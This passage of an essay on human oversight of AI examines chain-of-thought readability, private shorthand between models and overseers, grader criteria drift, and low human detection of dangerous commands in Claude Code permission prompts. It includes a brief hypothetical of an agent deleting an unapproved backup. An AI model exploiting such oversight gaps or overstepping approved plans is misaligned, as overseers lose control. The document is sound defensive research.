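and the figure grows without limit as the model approaches perfection. The researchers reply that if people can't solve a problem, a model that reasons as they do and still gets it right must mean something different by the same words. But it might instead have found a new argument that people can follow perfectly well. The proof therefore doesn't establish that capable models must become unreadable.

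The experimental evidence on this trade-off is mixed. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that penalising a model for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that an extra reward made the reasoning matter more to the model's answer and helped an outside checker reach the same answer, without reducing accuracy.

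The reasoning of larger models looked readable in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI rater judge whether a person could follow the reasoning of five models on hard problems. The models scored between 97 and 99.9 per cent. These scores may overstate how readable the reasoning is, because the researchers counted only problems that the models had solved, and because a language model may be able to follow text that a person could not.

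In a more practical test, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*) gave two weaker models part of the reasoning from each of 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to leave less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was one of the most accurate models and left the most useful reasoning. Because the models differ in many ways, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the pattern.

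Two models appear in both studies. DeepSeek-R1 did well in both, but GPT-OSS 120B scored 99.7 per cent with the AI rater and came eleventh out of 12 when weaker models had to continue its reasoning. The two sets of problems only partly overlapped, which may explain some of the gap, but reasoning can also be easy to read and still skip a step the reader needs. Readability therefore depends on who has to read the reasoning and what they have to do with it.

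None of these models was working out a convention with a person. A private protocol could form if one overseer read a model's reasoning every day and gradually learned its idiom. The text would still seem clear to that overseer even when colleagues could no longer follow it.

### Shorthand and lost meaning

Some unusual language is just efficient. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) describes a method that replaces each common phrase in a model's reasoning with a single symbol, which shortened the text by 8.1 per cent on average. Anyone with the list of symbols can expand them into the original phrases, and the method removes no steps from the argument.

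Workplace jargon is similar. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. A new colleague would find the phrasing irritating but could learn it in an afternoon. Sullivan and Koller also quote a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning that contains the words "Ear illusions", which would be hard to define in a glossary.

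A reasonable test of shorthand is whether an outsider with a short glossary can recover the meaning, and whether the terms keep that meaning from one use to the next. Shorthand that looks like normal English causes the most trouble, because a reader who doesn't suspect that a word has shifted won't look it up. For example, one of Sullivan and Koller's models confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

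### Graders whose standards move

Conventions can also form on the overseer's side. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) describes "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. Some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs people have seen, so nobody could have written them all down beforehand.

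Suppose two lawyers each grade contract summaries from a different model. One model often leaves out termination dates, so its lawyer soon learns to check for those above all. The other gets the dates right but mixes up the parties, so its lawyer learns to check names. Each lawyer becomes good at judging one model, but if they swapped, each would look hardest for a mistake the new model rarely makes. If developers also trained each model on its own lawyer's grades, the models would improve on different things, and both lawyers would report steady progress.

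Much of the change in graders' criteria is ordinary learning. A lawyer who discovers that dates matter becomes a better grader. The change becomes a problem when only one grader knows a criterion, or when a grader relaxes a standard because the model never meets it. Developers can guard against both by asking graders to record each change with a reason and to regrade a sample of old outputs under the new criteria. Without these steps, developers may not be able to tell whether scores rose because the model improved or only because the standard changed.

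### Four ways to look for a private protocol

Swapping overseers is the most direct test. Let $P_{ij}$ be the percentage of planted faults that overseer $i$ catches when working with assistant $j$. The benefit of having one's own partner is

$$F=\frac{P_{11}+P_{22}}{2}-\frac{P_{12}+P_{21}}{2}$$

If two overseers catch 90 and 80 per cent with their own assistants, but 75 and 65 per cent after a swap, $F$ is 15 points. Differences in general skill between the overseers and in quality between the assistants cancel out. Part of the 15 points may reflect unfamiliarity, so the overseers should also try a new assistant that has learned from nobody. If they do just as badly with that one, there is no evidence that the swapped assistants had become specific to their partners. Researchers should record the first few attempts separately, because the pairs may still be learning, which may soon hide the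 problem.

Having a person return to an earlier model shows how the person has changed. In one of the typing studies that Reddy and colleagues reanalysed, 12 people used a fixed interface, then an adaptive one, then the fixed one again. The fixed interface was the same both times, so any difference between those two periods must come from the people or their circumstances. An overseer who does worse with the old model the second time has probably picked up habits that suit only the new one. Doing better suggests a more general skill, or just more practice. This test requires the developer to have kept the old model, along with its instructions, memory and tools.

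Withdrawing assistance shows what a person can still do alone. Nagarajan recommends reducing it in steps to find the point where more help stops serving the user's lasting goals. If code reviewers rely on an assistant's summaries, a developer could remove the summaries from a random sample of reviews. A drop in the number of faults caught may only show that the summaries are useful, but if reviewers catch fewer than they did before they had an assistant, they have probably lost some skill. This test needs a measurement from before reviewers started using the assistant, which few teams will have unless they plan for it.

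Outsiders can help show whether the pair's language is still readable. People who know the subject but not the pair would read a log of the exchange up to some point, then predict what the assistant will do next or explain what the overseer has just asked for. Half of them would get a glossary written by the pair. If the glossary lets them predict as well as the overseer, the pair has been using shorthand. If it makes no difference, either the glossary is poor or the meaning depends on something the pair can't put into words.

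Fluent messages need a further check because of cases like the elephants and the lion. The researchers could change one instruction in a way any outsider would understand and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes to match. Human readers should take part even where AI readers are cheaper, since the two may find different texts difficult. A developer can run the reading part of this test on saved logs without interrupting anyone's work, and save the more disruptive swaps until outsiders start to guess wrong.

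## How much relearning a person can carry

Whenever a developer swaps, resets or updates a machine that a person has adapted to, the person has to relearn part of it. People have limited time and patience for this. Research on neural interfaces gives some idea of how long the learning takes and why people sometimes give up.

### One visit to the laboratory

Madduri and colleagues estimate that getting started with a new interface takes hours or days. Researchers know less about what happens over months, because most human BCI studies run for fewer than 15 sessions, according to *Impact of dataset size and long-term ECoG-based BCI usage*.

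Some people don't gain control of a brain-computer interface (BCI) in the time they have. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Fully Automatic Co-Adaptive … Brain Computer Interface* (Acqualagna, Botrel and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 151 of the 168 people recruited, none of whom had used a BCI before. Each had one visit of up to four hours, including about an hour to fit the electrode cap. The task was to move a cursor by imagining movements of the left hand, the right hand or the feet. The decoder started from weights fitted to 48 other people and kept adapting without an expert adjusting it.

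The usual minimum for useful control in such a task is 70 per cent accuracy. In the last run, 34 of the 151 people (22.5 per cent) were clearly below it, down from 41 (27 per cent) three runs earlier. Madduri and colleagues therefore report that 22 per cent of 168 new users couldn't achieve efficient control, though the percentage is of the 151. The definition is also lenient, because "clearly below" meant scoring under about 59 per cent. Counting everyone who averaged less than 70 per cent over the last four runs raises the number to 61 people, or 40 per cent.

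A single visit can't show how many of the people who failed would still have failed after a week. The 16 people who averaged no better than chance improved towards the end, but the software had just refitted their decoders, so the improvement may not have come from practice. Some of the variation between people existed before they began. The strength of a brain rhythm at rest correlated with later accuracy at 0.53, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the variance in accuracy.

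The training may have misled some participants. In the first three runs, the cursor could move towards the correct target or back to the centre, but never towards a wrong target, because the researchers wanted to spare beginners the frustration of early failure. They now suspect that some people felt successful without producing the right signals, and were confused when accurate feedback began.

### Why one decoder takes hours and another takes a week

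People and animals can learn some decoders much faster than others. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) investigated why, using two monkeys that steered a cursor with 85 to 91 signals from the motor cortex. These signals don't vary independently. The activity of two neurons that receive the same input tends to rise and fall together, so the animal has difficulty raising one while lowering the other. The researchers summarised each day's activity with ten patterns of joint variation. They called the space of activity that these patterns can produce the intrinsic manifold.

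Each session began with a decoder that the monkey could use easily. The researchers then switched to one of two harder kinds. A "within-manifold" decoder kept the ten patterns but changed how each one moved the cursor, so the monkey could succeed by using familiar activity in a new way. An "outside-manifold" decoder required the neurons to vary together in unfamiliar combinations.

In 42 sessions with within-manifold decoders, the monkeys generally regained good control, but in 54 sessions with outside-manifold decoders, they mostly continued to do badly. When the researchers restored the easy decoder after a within-manifold one, the monkeys briefly did worse, which suggests they had learned something they now had to undo. They showed no such dip after an outside-manifold decoder.

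The two kinds of decoder disrupted control about equally at first, so the size of the initial drop didn't predict how long recovery would take. Sadtler and colleagues also checked that the harder kind hadn't required larger changes in the neurons' preferred directions.

More time helps. Neuroscience News' *Researchers discover how the brain changes when mastering a new skill* describes later work, led by Emily Oby, in which a monkey learned to use a decoder that required neural activity patterns it initially lacked. The monkey needed about a week of practice and some coaching, and new patterns appeared as it learned. Madduri and colleagues cite this work as evidence that changing a decoder gradually can help users master one that is too hard at first.

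Learning a new decoder doesn't have to harm performance with an old one. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that it can change the brain activity used for a familiar task without making performance worse. This is consistent with Ganguly and Carmena's finding that a monkey learned to use two decoders on the same day.

In 2026, researchers at Yale and the Université de Montréal extended the manifold result to people. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026), volunteers in an MRI scanner used their brain activity to steer an avatar through a virtual environment. They adapted quickly when a new mapping stayed within their intrinsic manifold, but made little progress when it didn't. DigiconAsia's *Researchers develop fast non-invasive brain-computer interface using brain geometry* (2026) reports that users learned to control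 the avatar in less than an hour. An earlier version of the paper, *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*, describes long learning times as a barrier to adopting BCIs.

Nobody has mapped anything like an intrinsic manifold for an overseer's judgement. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that similar constraints may apply to thinking, but they didn't test this. The distinction is still useful to check for. Suppose a lawyer reviews an AI system's contract summaries. If an update makes the system confuse names instead of dates, she can use her existing skills to check the names. If the system starts negotiating contracts by email, she may need skills she doesn't have. Both updates could disrupt her work equally on the first day, so a developer who wants to know how much relearning an update requires should measure how long people take to recover.

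### Why people stop using a prosthesis

Madduri and colleagues argue for easier interfaces by citing an abandonment rate of more than 40 per cent for upper-limb prostheses, a figure that comes from a small survey. Salminger, Stino and colleagues (2020), in *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees*, sent a questionnaire to 68 people in Austria who had lost all or part of an arm through injury, and found a rejection rate of 44 per cent. Their percentages imply only about 25 replies. With so few, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 27 to 63 per cent. *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm* cites a review of 25 years of research that found lower average rejection rates, 23 per cent for prostheses controlled by muscle signals and 26 per cent for those powered by body movement.

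Difficulty of learning is only one reason people give up. In the Austrian survey, 61 per cent of those who answered the question complained about comfort and 52 per cent about weight. Other studies list unreliable devices, late fitting, poor training and a perceived lack of need.

In *Beyond the Device* (2026), rehabilitation doctor Mitsunori Toda argues that the care around a prosthesis now matters more than the prosthesis itself. Toda notes that the Austrian respondents who had received no training had all stopped using their prostheses, though there were too few of them to prove anything. Many health systems pay for the prosthesis but rarely for the hours of training it requires. Toda also borrows the idea of "learned non-use" from stroke rehabilitation. A beginner struggles with the prosthesis, finds it quicker to do the job one-handed, and is rewarded each time for leaving the prosthesis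 off.

This mechanism is Toda's interpretation and has not been established. If it is right, the abandonment rate is less a measure of how much people can learn than of whether their early effort brings a benefit.

### Three demands on an overseer

An overseer usually can't stop using the AI system, but can stop reading its requests. This saves effort immediately, and because most requests are harmless, it seldom causes visible problems.

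Learning the system, staying attentive and relearning after a change place different demands on the overseer. A rough formula for the weekly hours is

$$H=\frac{L}{W}+A+\frac{R}{T}$$

Here $L$ is the time needed to learn the system at the start, spread over the $W$ weeks the person spends in the job. $A$ is the time spent each week checking the system's work, $R$ is the time needed to relearn the system after an update, and $T$ is the number of weeks between updates.

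With invented values of 40 hours of training over a 50-week year, ten hours of checking a week and 16 hours of relearning every four weeks, the total is

$$\frac{40}{50}+10+\frac{16}{4}=14.8$$

Better training materials would reduce $L$, but in this example $L$ accounts for less than an hour a week. The formula also treats an hour of checking as equally useful whenever it happens, but there is evidence that this isn't true.

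### A dangerous command after fifty harmless ones

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

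Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, caught the command. The detection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for its own product, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, which may have made them less careful than they would be in ordinary work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

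The sample is large enough to put the overall rate between about 11.5 and 15.7 per cent for people in this situation. The decline over a session is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, and those who reached 50 prompts may have got there by clicking faster. Boredom, tiredness and a growing belief that the prompts were harmless could each have contributed to the decline.

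Even testers who reached the dangerous command early missed it 83 per cent of the time, so shorter sessions might prevent some of the later decline but wouldn't make this kind of review reliable.

Anthropic also has figures from ordinary use, in which people reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People may well read plans more carefully, but plans also contain more to disagree with. Someone might reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, whereas most requests to run a test or open a file give no reason to object. To compare how carefully people review each, researchers would have to plant the same fault in plans and in individual commands.

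The low rejection rate could also be a sensible response to rare danger. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful reading takes 20 seconds, the overseer would spend more than five and a half hours reading for each dangerous request. Many people decide not to do this. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

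### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

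Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. If so, someone who uses automatic approval hasn't necessarily stopped supervising.

The figures don't show whether this strategy catches more mistakes. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. The average could also change without anyone changing their habits, because people who dislike supervising an agent may stop using the product before their 750th session.

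An interruption can also come too late. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong file, a programmer can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent has already emailed a customer list to the wrong address, the programmer can't undo that by stopping it.

### When supervision is tiring

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States and reported the results in *Harvard Business Review*. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14 per cent of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity, which the researchers call "brain fry". Participants described a buzzing feeling, headaches and difficulty concentrating. Workers who used several AI tools or supervised several agents were most at risk.

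In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) also link intensive oversight and heavier workloads to more errors, decision fatigue and a greater intention to quit. By contrast, workers who used AI to replace routine tasks reported less burnout. How tiring AI is may therefore depend on whether it removes work or adds something to supervise.

People know best whether they feel tired, but they can be wrong about why. The question specified AI as the cause and covered any fatigue that had ever happened, so one bad afternoon counted as much as a year of exhaustion. It also did not separate using AI from overseeing it. People who supervise several agents may have more demanding jobs, which might have tired them just as much without AI.

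The survey measured fatigue and Anthropic's experiment tested people with planted faults, but neither reported results for both. Researchers could combine the two by asking reviewers to rate their fatigue every half hour and planting faults throughout the day. If reviewers began missing more faults before they felt tired, asking them when they needed a break would be a poor safeguard.

### A budget for relearning

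Relearning adds to the work of checking whenever the system changes. Nobody has measured how long an overseer of a large AI system takes to recover from an update, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose it takes 16 hours to retry old cases and find out where the new version fails. In a 40-hour week, with $T$ weeks between updates, relearning takes up

$$\frac{16}{40T}$$

of the person's working time. That is 10 per cent if updates come every four weeks and 20 per cent if they come every two.

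Someone who can set aside only two hours a week needs eight weeks to complete the 16 hours. If the next update arrives after four weeks, they will be only halfway through, and some of what they have learned may be out of date. An overseer who supervises two unrelated systems on the same four-week schedule needs 20 per cent of their working time to keep up with both.

The calculation assumes that every update requires the same amount of relearning, which may not be true. If a developer releases the same improvements half as often, each release contains twice as much change. Suppose relearning takes six hours per update, plus 2.5 hours for each week's worth of changes. A four-week update still takes 16 hours, but a two-week update takes 11 and an eight-week update takes 26.

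Slower updates save time but postpone improvements. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimated the length of task that AI models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The table compares this growth with the two versions of the relearning budget.

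| Weeks between updates | Working time lost if every update takes 16 hours | Working time lost if larger updates take longer | Growth in task length over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 8 | 5% | 8% | 43% |
| 12 | 3% | 7.5% | 70% |

METR's trend follows the most capable models, so a particular product may improve faster or slower. The trend also doesn't measure how much an overseer has to relearn. A model that can complete longer tasks may make fewer mistakes on the old tasks and be easier to supervise on them.

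But people are likely to give it longer tasks too, which take longer to check. METR found that public models had reached task lengths of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If an overseer spends a tenth as long checking a task as a person would need to do it, checking takes six minutes for a one-hour task and two hours and 42 minutes for a 27-hour task. An update can therefore increase checking time long after the overseer has finished relearning.

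Some knowledge stays useful after an update. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which an AI model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. This expertise was knowledge of the subject, such as the rules for reconciling accounts, rather than of Claude's particular weaknesses.

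An accountant doesn't have to relearn accounting when the model changes. A working knowledge of the subject also gave people most of the benefit, and deep mastery added little. But the researchers measured whether people got what they wanted, not whether they caught hidden faults, and mastery may matter more for catching faults.

### Fewer decisions, slower updates and rotation

Asking people for fewer, larger decisions can reduce the load. Someone with half an hour a day for review can give 100 permission prompts 18 seconds each, or five plans six minutes each. This also fits how people already divide the work. In the Claude Code sessions, users made about 70 per cent of decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of decisions about how to do it.

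The difference in rejection rates suggests that people engage more with plans, but nobody has shown that they find more dangers when reviewing them. A plan may also leave the danger out. An agent with approval to tidy up a database may run short of disk space and delete a backup that the plan never mentioned. A sensible design would ask for approval of the plan and again before any action that can't be undone. Those later requests would have to be rare and look different from routine ones, or people might approve them out of habit.

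Research on neural interfaces gives some support for scheduled updates. Daily resets made a paralysed person's control worse, and Tortora and colleagues' racer kept his skill for a year with an unchanged decoder. For AI overseers, the case for scheduling depends on how much relearning every update requires regardless of its size. If that fixed amount is large, combining updates saves time. If relearning depends only on the total amount of change, combining updates just moves the work into fewer weeks. It could even add work, because an overseer who meets ten changes at once may struggle to work out which one caused a new fault.

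Developers can also reduce how much people must relearn after each update. Compatible updates preserve the behavior people have learned to trust, and in neural interfaces automatic recalibration can correct for drifting signals without requiring the user to learn a new skill. Urgent fixes shouldn't wait for a scheduled release, but developers can keep them small and tell overseers exactly what has changed.

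Rotating reviewers has the weakest evidence. Detection declined after 50 prompts, so it is reasonable to give reviewers breaks or move them to other work, but Anthropic's experiment did not test whether this restores their attention. If it does, their detection rate would presumably return to about the early 17 per cent. Two fresh reviewers who each independently caught 17 per cent of dangerous commands would together catch about 31 per cent, but this would take twice as much reviewer time.

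Rotation also multiplies the relearning. If three people share one full-time oversight job, each has about 53 hours of it in four weeks. If an update still takes each of them 16 hours to relearn, they would spend 30 per cent of their oversight time on it, compared with 10 per cent for a single overseer. Moving people between different AI systems would be harder still, since they would have to keep up with every system's updates. Workers in the fatigue survey who used several tools were also among those most at risk. A team that wants to rotate its reviewers could start by alternating oversight with unrelated work, which gives them a rest without another system to learn.
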